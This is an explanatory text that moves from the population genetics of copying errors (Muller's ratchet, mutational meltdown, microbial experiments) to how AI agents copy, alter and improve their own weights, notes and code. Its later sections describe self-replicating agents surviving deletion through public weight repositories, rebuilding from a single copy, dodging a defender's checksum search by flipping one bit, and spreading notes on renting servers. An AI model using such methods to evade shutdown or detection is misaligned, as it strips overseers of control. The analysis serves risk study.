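Haigh's model, like Eigen's, keeps the population at a constant size. Suppose instead that a habitat has room for a million individuals and an undamaged individual could leave ten offspring. With $U=1$, the load reduces the average number of offspring to 3.7. The population still fills its habitat, and the surplus dies for lack of room. But every click of the ratchet reduces the average by another 10%. After 13 clicks it is 0.94, and the population starts to shrink.

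At that rate the population would fall to 10,000 within about 70 generations even if the ratchet stopped. Instead, the ratchet clicks faster, because a smaller population has fewer genomes in its least damaged class. Each click makes the population shrink faster, until it goes extinct. Biologists call this process mutational meltdown.

Steve Howard and Lively simulated a clone, a line of females that reproduce without sex, in competition with a sexual population. The clone replaced the sexual population within 50 generations, because all its offspring were female, compared with half in the sexual population, but the ratchet drove it to extinction after about 500 generations. They then added parasites that evolved to infect whichever genotype was most common. Each time the clone spread, the parasites reduced its numbers to a lower point than before, and it died out without ever replacing the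 sexual population.

### Experiments on viruses and bacteria

In 1990 Lin Chao demonstrated the ratchet in a virus for the first time, using φ6. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Researchers spread the virus thinly over a layer of bacteria. Each virus particle kills the bacteria around it and leaves a clear spot, called a plaque, which contains only its own descendants. They pick one plaque at random, use it to start the next round, and repeat, so selection can remove few harmful mutations.

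Chao ran 20 lineages in this way, and after 40 transfers they had lost 22% of their fitness on average. *The Signatures of Natural Selection and Molecular Evolution in Fusarium graminearum Virus* (Heo, Yu and colleagues, 2020) lists this result with similar ones for other viruses. The last column below gives the average loss per transfer.

| Virus | Transfers | Fitness lost | Loss per transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
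| φ6 | 40 | 22% | 0.6% |
| Foot-and-mouth disease virus | 30 | 35% | 1.4% |
| Vesicular stomatitis virus | 20 | 38% | 2.4% |
| HIV-1 | 15 | 82% | 10.8% |

The figures are only roughly comparable because the viruses multiply for different numbers of generations between transfers. A few lineages in such experiments gained fitness, but most declined.

Singhal and colleagues report that models with only harmful mutations fitted the φ6 results better than models with beneficial ones. In a later φ6 experiment, from 2007, researchers also sequenced the genomes. Some lineages had more mutations than drops in fitness, so some mutations probably did no harm.

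Bacteria decline much more slowly. Andersson and Hughes (1996), in *Muller's ratchet decreases fitness of a DNA-based microbe*, grew 444 lineages of *Salmonella* without sex and under strong genetic drift. After 1,700 generations, 1% of the lineages had clearly lost fitness. At the usual bacterial rate of about 0.003 errors per genome per generation, each lineage would have acquired about five mutations by then. Most of these must have been harmless or too mild to slow growth noticeably.

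Errors do not seem to be milder in DNA genomes than in RNA genomes. In *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* (2009), Domingo-Calap, Cuevas and Sanjuán passed three DNA viruses and three RNA viruses from plaque to plaque and treated them with chemicals that cause mutations. The average effect of the accumulated mutations was similar in both groups. They then made single random changes to the genomes of two of the viruses. In φX174, a DNA virus, 20% of the changes were lethal and the others lowered fitness by 13% on average. In Qβ, an RNA virus, 29% were lethal and the others lowered fitness by 10% on average. On this evidence, DNA-based microbes decline slowly mainly because they make fewer errors.

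Single-particle transfers are an extreme test. They show that harmful mutations outweigh helpful ones when selection is weak, but they cannot show how often the ratchet clicks in a population of thousands or millions.

### What slows or stops the ratchet

Larger populations can even regain lost fitness. Burch and Chao started with a φ6 virus that earlier single-plaque transfers had weakened, then transferred between 10 and 10,000 viruses in each round. The larger populations recovered faster because they were more likely to produce mutations with large benefits, while the smaller ones improved in small steps. Fitness can recover without exact reversals because a compensatory mutation offsets the harm of an earlier one elsewhere in the genome. The number of mutations can therefore keep rising during recovery.

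The population size needed to avoid losing fitness depends on how fit the population already is. In vesicular stomatitis virus, an unfit strain gained fitness when researchers transferred five clones at a time, but a very fit strain needed thirty just to maintain its fitness. A damaged genome probably has more faults that a single mutation could compensate for. If so, the decline would slow as fitness fell and might stop well short of extinction.

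The ratchet also slows if each further mutation does more harm than the last, since selection then becomes stronger as damage accumulates. Jain (2008), in *Loss of least-loaded class in asexual populations due to drift and epistasis*, found that even a very small effect of this kind eventually stops the ratchet. RNA viruses may not benefit from this effect, since Burch and Chao found that new mutations in φ6 did less harm to viruses that were already unfit.

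Some organisms exchange genetic material without sex in the ordinary sense. The genome of φ6 has three separate pieces, and when two viruses infect the same cell, their offspring can inherit a mixture. Early experiments found that this reversed the ratchet. Many bacteria take up DNA that dead cells have released. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* presents a model in which this DNA contains more harmful mutations on average than the living population does, so taking it up usually makes a genome worse. Occasionally, though, it replaces a faulty stretch with a sound one and recreates a less damaged genome. This stops the ratchet if the bacteria take up DNA often enough.

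Evidence from nature is mixed. In *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, Howe and Denver (2008) studied the mitochondria of a small worm. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have their own DNA, which normally passes from mother to offspring without recombination. In some wild worms, some of this DNA was missing a stretch it needs to work, and worms with more of the defective DNA had fewer offspring. Howe and Denver also found mutations that probably reduce the amount of defective DNA.

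*E. coli* has kept many genes that a simple reading of the ratchet predicts it would lose. It needs 59 genes to make its amino acids, and *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* puts the chance of a disabling mutation at between one in ten million and one in a million per gene per generation. Without selection, a lineage would lose one of these genes within roughly 17,000 to 170,000 generations. Most wild strains still have a working set, but strains of *Shigella*, close relatives that live only in humans, usually do not.

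The Amazon molly is an all-female fish species whose offspring are normally clones of their mothers. Biologists modelled the ratchet in this species, and many combinations of realistic values predicted extinction in less time than the species is thought to have existed. Compensatory mutations may have helped it survive. Amazon mollies also need sperm from males of related species to start their eggs developing, and a little of the males' undamaged DNA may occasionally get into the offspring. The model may also have overestimated how many mutations arise or how much harm they do.

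### Why copying never becomes perfect

Errors impose a load and drive the ratchet, but one obstacle to evolving error-free copying is that proofreading takes time and energy. An enzyme that rejects more wrong symbols also tends to reject more correct ones. Ordinary poliovirus lacks the more accurate copying enzyme that evolved under ribavirin, which suggests that the extra accuracy has drawbacks.

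In 2010, the geneticist Michael Lynch proposed another obstacle, which he called the drift barrier. According to the load formula, a small reduction in $U$ raises fitness by about the same amount in the long run. A bacterium that makes 0.003 errors per genome gains at most 0.15% in fitness by halving its error rate, and each further halving gains half as much as the one before. Genetic drift outweighs selection once an advantage falls below roughly one divided by the population size. In a population of 10,000, that limit is 0.01%, and the fifth halving gains slightly less than that. Meanwhile, mutations that slightly damage the copying machinery keep arising, and drift allows some of them to spread.

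Selection for accuracy is much stronger when errors are common. In one laboratory population of *E. coli*, a mutation raised the rate of single-symbol errors 150-fold. Further mutations later cut that rate by 40 to 60% in two lineages, and both lineages spread.

The drift barrier implies that species with larger populations should copy their genomes more accurately, but it probably does not explain the error rate of bacteria by itself. In a population of 100 million, selection could in principle favour an improvement in accuracy that raised fitness by only a millionth of a percent, which would allow far fewer errors than bacteria make. The extra time and energy that accurate copying takes, or the steady supply of mutations that damage the copying machinery, may stop bacteria well short of that limit.

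## How model weights are copied exactly, and what follows

Computers can make perfect copies far more easily than bacteria could, even though cables, disks and memory chips all make errors. The receiving machine checks each part of a copy before using it, and the sender can replace any part that fails the check as long as the original exists.

### A copy, step by step

Suppose that an agent copies a model with 70 billion weights to another machine. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the file contains 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. A careful copy goes like this:

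1. The sender computes a checksum of the whole file.
2. It splits the file into blocks and computes a shorter checksum for each one.
3. It sends the blocks, each with its checksum.
4. The receiver recomputes the checksum of every block that arrives. If the two numbers differ, it discards the block and the sender sends it again.
5. Once it has all the blocks, the receiver computes the checksum of the whole file and compares it with the sender's. It loads the model only if they match.

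The receiver doesn't need to identify which bits were wrong. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, performs the middle three steps automatically on packets of up to about 1,500 bytes. *Keep it beautiful* (2008), a programmer's blog post, describes a network card that corrupted about nine packets in ten. Files still got through, but at roughly a tenth of the card's normal speed.

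In Eigen's model, every miscopied sequence joins the population as a mutant, whereas a corrupted block of model weights never becomes part of a running agent. Transfer errors slow the sender but do not harm its offspring, so they reduce fitness only if transfer speed limits how many copies an agent can make.

### Why the length of the file stops mattering

Without any checking, Eigen's formula would apply to the file as it does to a genome. If an intact model leaves twice as many copies as a damaged one ($\sigma=2$), the highest error rate at which the intact model survives is

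$$u=\frac{\ln 2}{1.12\times10^{12}}\approx 6\times10^{-13}$$

or about 6 errors per 10 trillion bits. At an RNA virus's rate of one error per 10,000 symbols, each copy would contain about 110 million changed bits. Even at the rate of *E. coli*, one per billion, it would contain about 1,100, and a perfect copy would practically never occur.

Now add the checks. A receiver that could check only the finished file would need $e^{uL}$ attempts, on average, to get a perfect one. If it checks blocks of $b$ bits instead, each block needs about $e^{ub}$ attempts, and the total number of bits sent is

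$$L\,e^{ub}$$

The exponent now contains the length of a block, which an engineer can choose, instead of the length of the file, $L$. A file twice as long therefore takes twice as long to send, but each block needs no more attempts. Over a connection with the error rate of an RNA virus, blocks of 1,000 bits would need 1.1 attempts each on average, so the transfer would take about 11% longer, plus a little for the checksums.

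In *Re: The TCP and UDP checksum algorithm may soon need updating*, a message to an internet engineering mailing list, Levine mentions a group that sent its data as 4-gigabyte files. When the group started verifying checksums, it found that about 20% of the files had arrived corrupted, and resent them. The 140-gigabyte model would fill 35 such files. If each had an independent 80% chance of arriving intact, all 35 would arrive intact in only about one of every 2,500 attempts. Resending only the corrupted files would bring the total sent to about 44.

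Cells also correct errors locally, but any error that gets past both proofreading and mismatch repair stays in the genome, because the cell has no checksum for the finished copy.

The final check matters for files too, because short checksums miss some errors. TCP's checksum has 16 bits, so a randomly corrupted packet has one chance in 65,536 of passing. If someone had sent the 140-gigabyte model through the faulty network card, the card would have corrupted about 840 million packets along the way, and about 13,000 of those would have passed. People often check the whole file with SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The chance that a randomly corrupted file produces the same number as the original is about $2^{-256}$, or one in $10^{77}$.

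A matching checksum shows only that the copy is the same as the file the sender computed the checksum from. If that file was already damaged, every copy inherits the damage and still passes the check.

### Error rates in real hardware

Real hardware errors come in bursts, whereas Eigen's model assumes that errors occur independently at each symbol. *checksum failure is a kernel bug* describes an investigation at Twitter, where on most days no machine received a packet with a bad TCP checksum. Then a switch failed and corrupted about 10% of the packets that passed through it.

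Network links have their own checks, but these don't cover the whole route. Stone and Partridge, in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, found that one internet packet in 30,000 failed its TCP checksum, even on links whose own checks should have missed only one error in four billion. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (2015) gives one reason. A switch computes a new link check for each packet it forwards, so if it corrupts a packet internally, the damaged data goes out with a valid check. At Twitter, some damaged data reached a cache, a store of frequently used data, and kept causing errors after engineers had replaced the switch, until they cleared the cache. Checking the whole file on the machine that will run it covers every earlier step of the transfer.

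Disks corrupt data as well. Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues analysed 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months and found more than 400,000 checksum mismatches, or about one for every four drives. According to *Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (2008), a block can fail its check because a component garbled it, or because the drive wrote only part of it or wrote it in the wrong place. Storage systems therefore "scrub" their disks. StorageMojo's *latent sector errors in disk drives* (2008) explains that a scrub reads each sector, computes its checksum and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the system rebuilds the sector from other disks in the same group. Dormant seeds and spores have no such protection, so damage to their DNA builds up until they become active and can repair it.

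Error rates vary widely between types of memory chip. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compares two large fleets. Ordinary server memory at ByteDance had 0.07 errors per device per month, while an older generation of the stacked memory used next to AI chips had 35 at Huawei. The two fleets did different work, so the comparison is loose. Most such errors do no harm because the memory stores a few extra bits with each block, which let it correct any single wrong bit and detect any two. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, uncorrectable errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, or about once per GPU every 34 years. In another cluster, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports one memory-related error per 26,093 machine-hours, or about three machine-years, excluding errors the hardware failed to contain.

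In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result and reports no error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that such faults get past error-correcting codes, and that heat, heavy use and the number of devices make them more likely in large systems. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect its model training every one to two weeks.

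Silent corruption is a small threat to copying. If a faulty chip miscalculates a checksum, the receiver will almost certainly reject a good copy and request another, since a bad copy passes only if the miscalculated checksum happens to match the expected one. Training is more vulnerable because a fault can change the weights before anyone has computed a checksum for them. *TrainSDC* notes that some of these errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. An agent that fine-tuned itself on faulty hardware could pass on changes that nobody chose, much as an organism passes on mutations.

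Errors can also occur while a model runs, in the copy of the weights that the computer has loaded from disk into memory. A flipped bit there changes how that one agent behaves until it reloads the file. If the agent makes its offspring from the file on disk, they do not inherit the change, just as children do not inherit a mutation in a parent's skin.

### What a flipped bit does to a model

Eigen's formula, as used above, treats every changed bit as harmful, but most changed bits in a model's weights have no noticeable effect.

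In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one bit gives a number's sign, eight give its exponent, which sets its scale, and seven give its digits. Ko and colleagues work out how flipping each kind of bit changes the number. Flipping a digit bit changes it by at most half, and flipping the sign bit reverses its sign. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7\times10^{38}$. In their tests on a Llama model with about a billion weights, flips of the sign and digit bits hardly mattered until about one such bit in 100,000 was wrong. They then flipped only top exponent bits, about 1.5 per run on average, and in 10 of 100 runs the model scored little better than chance. Nearly all of these flips hit intermediate results rather than stored weights, because the model had 156 billion intermediate results. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) likewise found flips in low-order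 bits almost harmless and flips in the highest-order bits the most damaging.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit of a weight at a time in three models and measured the effect on 13 tasks. When the flip came before the model had read the prompt, accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average. The largest fall was on a programming test, from 42.4% to 38.2%. Averages like these could result from a few very damaging flips among many harmless ones. For example, mean accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 76.3% to 74.9%, the same fall that would result if one flip in 37 reduced the models to guessing among four answers and the other 36 had no effect.

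Another experiment shows more directly that the damage is uneven. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped three in every 10,000 bits in a small model with 8-bit weights. This error rate is higher than a norovirus's and meant hundreds of thousands of flips per trial. The model stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but in 26 its text predictions collapsed. Liu and Chen traced some of these collapses to a single bit each. In those cases, the affected weights all multiplied the same internal signal, which was about 30 times as strong as its neighbours and so magnified the error. The model's 8-bit weights have no exponent, which limits how much one flip can change them, so larger models in 16-bit formats may be less tolerant.

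Some models depend heavily on a few particular weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed weights of this kind that earlier researchers had identified. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold in one model with about a billion weights, and four other models also collapsed. In five further models, they chose weights by size instead, and zeroing those had no measurable effect. These five models may have no such critical weights, or size may be the wrong way to find them.

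This tolerance raises Eigen's limit just as neutral mutations do. If only one bit flip in 37 harmed a copy, the 70-billion-weight model could tolerate 37 times as many errors, or about 2 per 100 billion bits. That is still far below *E. coli*'s error rate. So the model would need checksums at biological error rates, even though its weights tolerate errors much better than a virus's genome does.

### Haigh's model without mutation

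With exact copying, the number of new harmful mutations per genome, $U$, is zero. Haigh's formula for the size of the least damaged class becomes

$$n_0=Ne^{-0/s}=N$$

When copying is exact, the least damaged class is the whole population, whatever its size, so it cannot disappear by chance unless every copy does. Mutation load, $1-e^{-U}$, is also zero, because the rate of harmful mutation, $U$, is zero.

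Because model weights are copied exactly, a bottleneck, in which only a few individuals found the next generation, does not degrade them. Chao's φ6 viruses lost fitness over 40 single-virus transfers, but a weights file passed through 40 machines in sequence, with a check at each step, would be identical to the original. An agent reduced to one surviving copy could rebuild a population of a million with no loss of quality. A small population is still vulnerable, because one copy is easier to delete than a million. In a mixed population, a bottleneck can also eliminate a rare model by chance.

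The loss of a good version can be reversed, unlike in Muller's ratchet, because anyone who has kept an old file can copy it back. Tierra, a computer world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, already kept an archive of earlier versions. According to Ray's page *Mutation*, a "genebank manager" detected new genotypes among the self-copying programs and saved each one to disk once it had copied itself twice. It gave each a name and recorded its immediate ancestor, so that researchers could reconstruct the family tree.

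An archive works only if its file stays intact and the agent or a person can still reach it. Keeping the file intact requires periodic error correction or spare copies. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested fetched their weights from a public repository, so those weights would survive even if someone deleted every running agent. Restoring an ancestor discards any useful changes its descendants made. Someone also has to notice first that the present version is worse, which may be hard if the damage shows up only on rare tasks.

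This applies only to copies of the file itself. Storing the weights in fewer bits, or training each new model on the previous model's answers, loses information that a checksum cannot recover.

### What identical copies give up

Exact copies of one model have no inherited variance in their weights, so by Fisher's theorem selection on the weights stops. A mixture of models evolves for a while and then stops too. Suppose one model makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more copies per generation than the only other model. It reaches 99% after about 96 generations. By then there is almost no variance left for selection to act on, and neither model has improved.

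Identical copies also share every weakness. Suppose each distinct model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker shut it down. Among 1,000 unrelated models, about ten have such a flaw and the rest survive an attack. Among 1,000 copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all do. The expected loss is ten agents either way, but one attack can destroy the whole population only if its members are identical. The clone in Howard and Lively's simulation was vulnerable to parasites for the same reason.

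Uniformity also makes copies easy to recognise. Identical files have identical checksums, so a defender who has found one copy can search other machines for that checksum. Ray kept his evolving programs inside a simulated computer partly because he feared that worms or viruses would become hard to eradicate if their code kept changing. But changing a single low-order bit is enough to defeat a checksum search, because it gives the file a new checksum and leaves the model's performance the same. Other kinds of search might still find the altered copy.

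### Tierra and computer worms

Computer worms and viruses copied themselves long before AI agents could. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes them as able to replicate but probably unable to evolve. Worms change over the years mainly because people write new versions. Copying supplies almost no variation, and Ray thought that random errors would not help, because a random change to the machine code of a real computer almost always breaks the program. Hintze's self-copying programs were just as fragile. An agent's weights survive most random changes, so they can take much more random damage than its code can.

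To get programs to evolve, Ray had to change both the machine language and how programs were copied. His language had only 32 instructions. Ordinary programs jump to a numbered address in memory, which becomes wrong when code shifts. Tierran programs instead jump to the nearest matching pattern of instructions.

Ray then deliberately made the simulated computer unreliable. When programs copied themselves, the system flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The original ancestor had 80 instructions, so between 3% and 8% of its copies contained a copying error. The system also flipped bits at random throughout memory, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed, and occasionally carried out an instruction wrongly, for example by adding two instead of one.

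With these errors, the population evolved. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasites appeared that skipped part of the work of copying and used their neighbours' code. Resistant hosts followed, then parasites of the parasites. Neither parasites nor resistant hosts would have appeared if every program had remained an exact copy of the ancestor. Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, found that how fast Tierran populations adapted depended on the mutation rate and the population size, both of which the experimenter sets.

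Reliable computers make exact copying possible, but the program doing the copying still has to carry it out correctly. Ray observed that once a Tierran community had become complex enough, it kept evolving even without the artificial errors. Some parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code from one program to another. He had not worked out how, but suspected that they could not tell living programs from dead or unfinished ones. The offspring would have differed from their parents even on perfect simulated hardware. An AI agent that runs its own copying procedure could also produce altered copies if it skips the final check or mixes up two versions of a file.

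### Why identical weights can behave differently

Two agents with the same weights can act differently. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and the program around it usually picks among them at random, which is called sampling. If two copies start from the same prompt and have a 1% chance of picking different tokens at each step, the chance that they still agree after 500 tokens is under 1%. After the first difference, each continues from its own text, so they can end up with different plans. Huang and colleagues had to turn sampling off and always take the most probable token to get the same output from the same weights each time.

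A model's offspring inherit its prompts, tools and notes, but not the luck in sampling that can make one copy more successful than another. Suppose one of two identical models writes down a reliable way to rent servers and passes the note to its copies. The note helps them leave more offspring, so it spreads with them. Differences in prompts and tools could also reduce the danger of shared weaknesses, because an attack that depends on a particular prompt or tool may fail against a copy that has a different one.

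A computer can copy an agent's notes and prompts as exactly as it copies weights, but agents and their users keep rewriting them, so they differ between agents. Selection can act on those differences even when every agent in the population runs the same model.

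## Random mutation in biology and deliberate change in AI systems

An agent rewrites its notes to improve them, whereas biologists call mutation random. By that they mean only that a mutation is no more likely to arise where it would help than where it would do nothing or do harm. In symbols, a mutation $m$ is random if

$$P(m\text{ arises}\mid m\text{ would help})=P(m\text{ arises}\mid m\text{ would not help})$$

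Random mutations need not be equally common. In mammals, a C that stands before a G mutates about ten times as often as most other letters, mainly because cells attach a chemical tag that makes the C prone to turn into a T. Geneticists call this biased mutation. The bias is the same whether the T helps or harms the animal, so these mutations still satisfy the equation. Directed variation violates the equation because a change that looks useful is more likely to happen.

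### The fluctuation test

In the early 1940s, nobody knew whether bacteria mutate at random. When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, it kills nearly all the cells, but a few survive and grow into resistant colonies. Either contact with the virus makes the survivors resistant, or they were resistant already. *Historical Highlight* (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024) describes the experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück devised in 1943 to find out which was true.

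Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures separately and added the virus only at the end. If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant, and cultures of equal size should have similar numbers of survivors. If resistance arises by mutation while the culture grows, the number of survivors depends on when the mutation happens. In a culture that starts from one cell and doubles ten times, a mutation after two doublings leaves 256 resistant cells out of 1,024, while one after eight doublings leaves four.

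The expected spread is easy to work out. Let each new cell be a resistant mutant with a small probability $\mu$. After doubling number $k$ there are $2^k$ cells, and each will have $2^{10-k}$ descendants at the end. Every doubling therefore adds the same number of resistant cells on average, $1024\mu$, and all ten together add $10{,}240\mu$. In the variance, each mutation counts by the square of the number of its descendants, so the early ones dominate:

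$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}2^k\mu\,(2^{10-k})^2\approx 2^{20}\mu$$

The variance is about 100 times the mean. If the virus caused resistance in each cell independently, the variance would roughly equal the mean.

In the real cultures, the most common result was no resistant bacteria, while one or a few cultures had hundreds. The variance between small cultures ranged from 41 to 3,498. In three experiments, Luria and Delbrück also took ten samples from a single large culture and found variances of only 15, 27 and 3.8, so their way of counting had not produced the spread between small cultures. *Criticality in the Luria-Delbrück model with an arbitrary mutation rate* (2024) calls the large ratio of variance to mean the key experimental result. Microbiologists still use the test to estimate mutation rates, according to *Phenotypic delay in the evolution of bacterial antibiotic resistance*.

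The test answered the question for one virus and one strain of bacteria, and Luria and Delbrück wrote that it remained to be seen whether the answer held generally. *Luria-Delbruck, revisited* (2017) argues that the data exclude a purely induced origin of resistance but not a mixture, in which most resistant cells arise by earlier mutation and some in response to the virus. Luria and Delbrück were also lucky in their choice of strain. About half of bacteria have a defence called CRISPR, which produces heritable resistance in response to a virus, but Greenspan and Kukan note that this strain had no working version of it.

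### Borderline cases in biology

The virus killed sensitive cells too quickly for them to respond by mutating. In 1988 the British molecular biologist John Cairns and two colleagues used starvation instead, which acts more slowly. They spread *E. coli* that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. The starving cells stayed alive, and new mutants that could use lactose kept appearing for days. Without lactose, such mutants did not accumulate. Cairns suggested that bacteria might be able to choose which mutations to produce.

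Later experiments on a related strain undermined that idea, because the starving cells also acquired mutations in genes unrelated to lactose. Biologists have proposed two explanations. Starvation may make cells use less accurate repair enzymes, which raises the error rate throughout the genome. Alternatively, some cells may have carried extra copies of the partly working lactose gene before they reached the plates. These cells would have grown slowly on lactose, and each further copy of the gene would have given the correcting mutation another place to occur.

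*Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* supports the extra-copies explanation in a different bacterium. Starvation was thought to have induced the mutants in this species too, but their numbers varied widely between independent cultures, as in the 1943 experiment. The original duplications must therefore have arisen before starvation began, and two other methods supported the same conclusion.

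Many bacteria mutate faster under stress. Stress affects when mutations happen but not which ones, and most of the extra mutations are still useless or harmful. The immune system also controls where mutations happen. When a B cell, which makes antibodies, responds to an infection, an enzyme raises the mutation rate roughly a millionfold in the genes for the part of the antibody that binds to the invader. The enzyme does not favour changes that improve binding, but B cells whose antibodies bind better divide, and most of the others die. The animal's offspring do not inherit these changes.

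In biology, CRISPR comes closest to directed variation. A bacterium that survives a viral attack can insert a short piece of the virus's DNA, called a spacer, into its own genome. RNA copies of the spacer then guide an enzyme to cut matching DNA. The bacterium's descendants inherit the spacer and the resistance it provides. The threat therefore determines the content of the change. But the cell cannot evaluate a spacer before inserting it, and it sometimes inserts a piece of its own DNA, which can kill it.

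Bacteria also take up whole genes from other bacteria. These genes have often worked in another organism, so they are more likely to be useful than a random change of the same size. But needing a particular gene does not usually make a cell more likely to take it up.

### Guided variation in human culture

Human culture provides a clearer case of directed change, and anthropologists had a mathematical theory of it long before AI agents existed. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described guided variation, in which people copy a practice, improve it through their own trial and error, and pass on the improved version. Suppose that farmers learn a planting date from their parents and then experiment. If $x$ is the date they inherit, $H$ is the best date, and their experiments close a fraction $a$ of the gap, their children inherit

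$$x'=x+a(H-x)$$

With $a$ at one fifth, a third of the original gap remains after five generations. The gap shrinks even if all the farmers start with the same date, because the change comes from learning, not from differences between farmers. In the Price equation, this change belongs entirely to the transmission term. Boyd and Richerson distinguished it from biased transmission, in which farmers copy the neighbour with the best harvest. Biased transmission works only if the neighbours already differ.

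Guided variation needs a standard for judging results, such as the size of the harvest. Farmers who misjudged that size would move just as steadily towards the wrong planting date.

According to Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted in 1991 that artificial organisms would pass on acquired characteristics directly and innovate by design, and that control over their evolution could shift from people to the organisms. Lo and Zhao distinguish self-directed evolution from ordinary Lamarckian inheritance because the agent also generates several variants of itself, tests them, keeps the best and decides how many to try.

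### How an AI system can change itself

An agent can change any of its parts, but some changes take far more resources than others. The table lists the main methods, ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Change | What a copy inherits | What the change needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing prompts and notes | Text files | Permission to edit the files, and a few calls to a model | Restore the old text |
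| Rewriting scaffold code | Program files | The same, plus somewhere safe to run the new code | Restore the old code |
| Training a small adapter | A small extra file of weights | The model's weights, training data, and slightly more memory than running the model | Remove the extra file |
| Full fine-tuning | A new weights file | The weights, training data, and about eight times as much memory as running the model | Reload a saved copy of the old file |
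| Merging models | A new weights file | Two or more compatible models | Reload saved copies of the parents |

Even an agent whose model is stored on a company's server can edit its own notes and code. In Anthropic's test, the small model almost doubled its success rate over five generations through notes alone. A bad note is easy to delete once someone finds it, but by then the agent may have written other notes that rely on it.

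Changing the code can give the agent abilities that text alone cannot, such as a new tool. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task, and Gödel Agent, which alters its own program as it runs. As with a flipped bit in memory, copies do not inherit such a change unless the agent also writes it to disk. Editing code is also riskier than editing notes, because a faulty edit can disable the tool the agent needs to repair it.

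Training is far more demanding. The usual method of full fine-tuning stores five numbers for each weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, they take up:

| What the computer stores | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The weights at 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, which show how to adjust each weight | 2 | 140 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weights, at 32 bits | 4 | 280 GB |
| A running average of the gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
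| A running average of their squares | 4 | 280 GB |
| All of these | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Running the model needs only the 140 GB in the top row, plus some working memory, which two AI chips with 80 GB each could hold. The 1,120 GB for training would fill 14 of these chips, and training needs still more memory to store activations, the intermediate results of the calculation.

Adapters avoid most of this memory use. In low-rank adaptation, the most common method, training leaves the original weights, which form large tables of numbers called matrices, unchanged. For each matrix $W$, training finds two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the model uses $W+BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. Two thin matrices that are 16 numbers wide contain 262,144 between them, or 0.4% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole model would have roughly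 270 million numbers. Training it would take about 4 GB on top of the 140 GB, again before activations, and the finished file would be about half a gigabyte.

An adapter works only with the model it was made for, so a copy needs both files. Fine-tuning the whole model changes the model's own weights, leaving no separate part to remove. Further training cannot reliably restore the original weights, and fine-tuning may have damaged some abilities while adding others, so a careful agent would keep the original file.

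Merging combines existing models, most simply by averaging each weight of one with the corresponding weight of the other. This needs no training, and it needs little memory because a computer can process one matrix at a time. Most of the computation goes into training the parent models. The parents usually have to descend from the same base model, since weights in the same position of two separately trained models rarely serve the same function. The original weights can't be recovered from their average, so here too undoing the change requires a saved copy.

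### Generate, test and keep

Agents that improve themselves usually work on a copy:

1. The program copies the parent's files.
2. An agent edits the copy.
3. The edited version attempts a set of test tasks.
4. An evaluator, the test or judge that decides which versions to keep, compares its score with a standard.
5. The program keeps the new version as a possible parent or deletes it.

A bad edit costs the time and computing power of one test, whereas a harmful mutation costs the lineage offspring.

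Testing lets a lineage improve even when most edits do harm. Suppose that 90 edits in 100 lower an agent's score by five points and the other ten raise it by two. The average edit lowers the score by 4.3 points. If the program tests each edit accurately and keeps only improvements, the lineage instead gains an average of 0.2 points per attempt. In general, if an edit changes the score by $\Delta$, the expected gain is

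$$\mathrm{E}[\max(0,\Delta)]$$

which can never be negative. Whether this gain belongs to the selection term or the transmission term of the Price equation depends on whether one counts the deleted versions as offspring. The formula also assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes. With a noisy test, a lucky score can get a harmful edit accepted.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

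The experiment started with one coding agent, built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked a parent from an archive of agents. Another model, o1, read the log of a task the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement, which the parent wrote into a copy of its own code. The copy then attempted ten tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and attempted 50 more.

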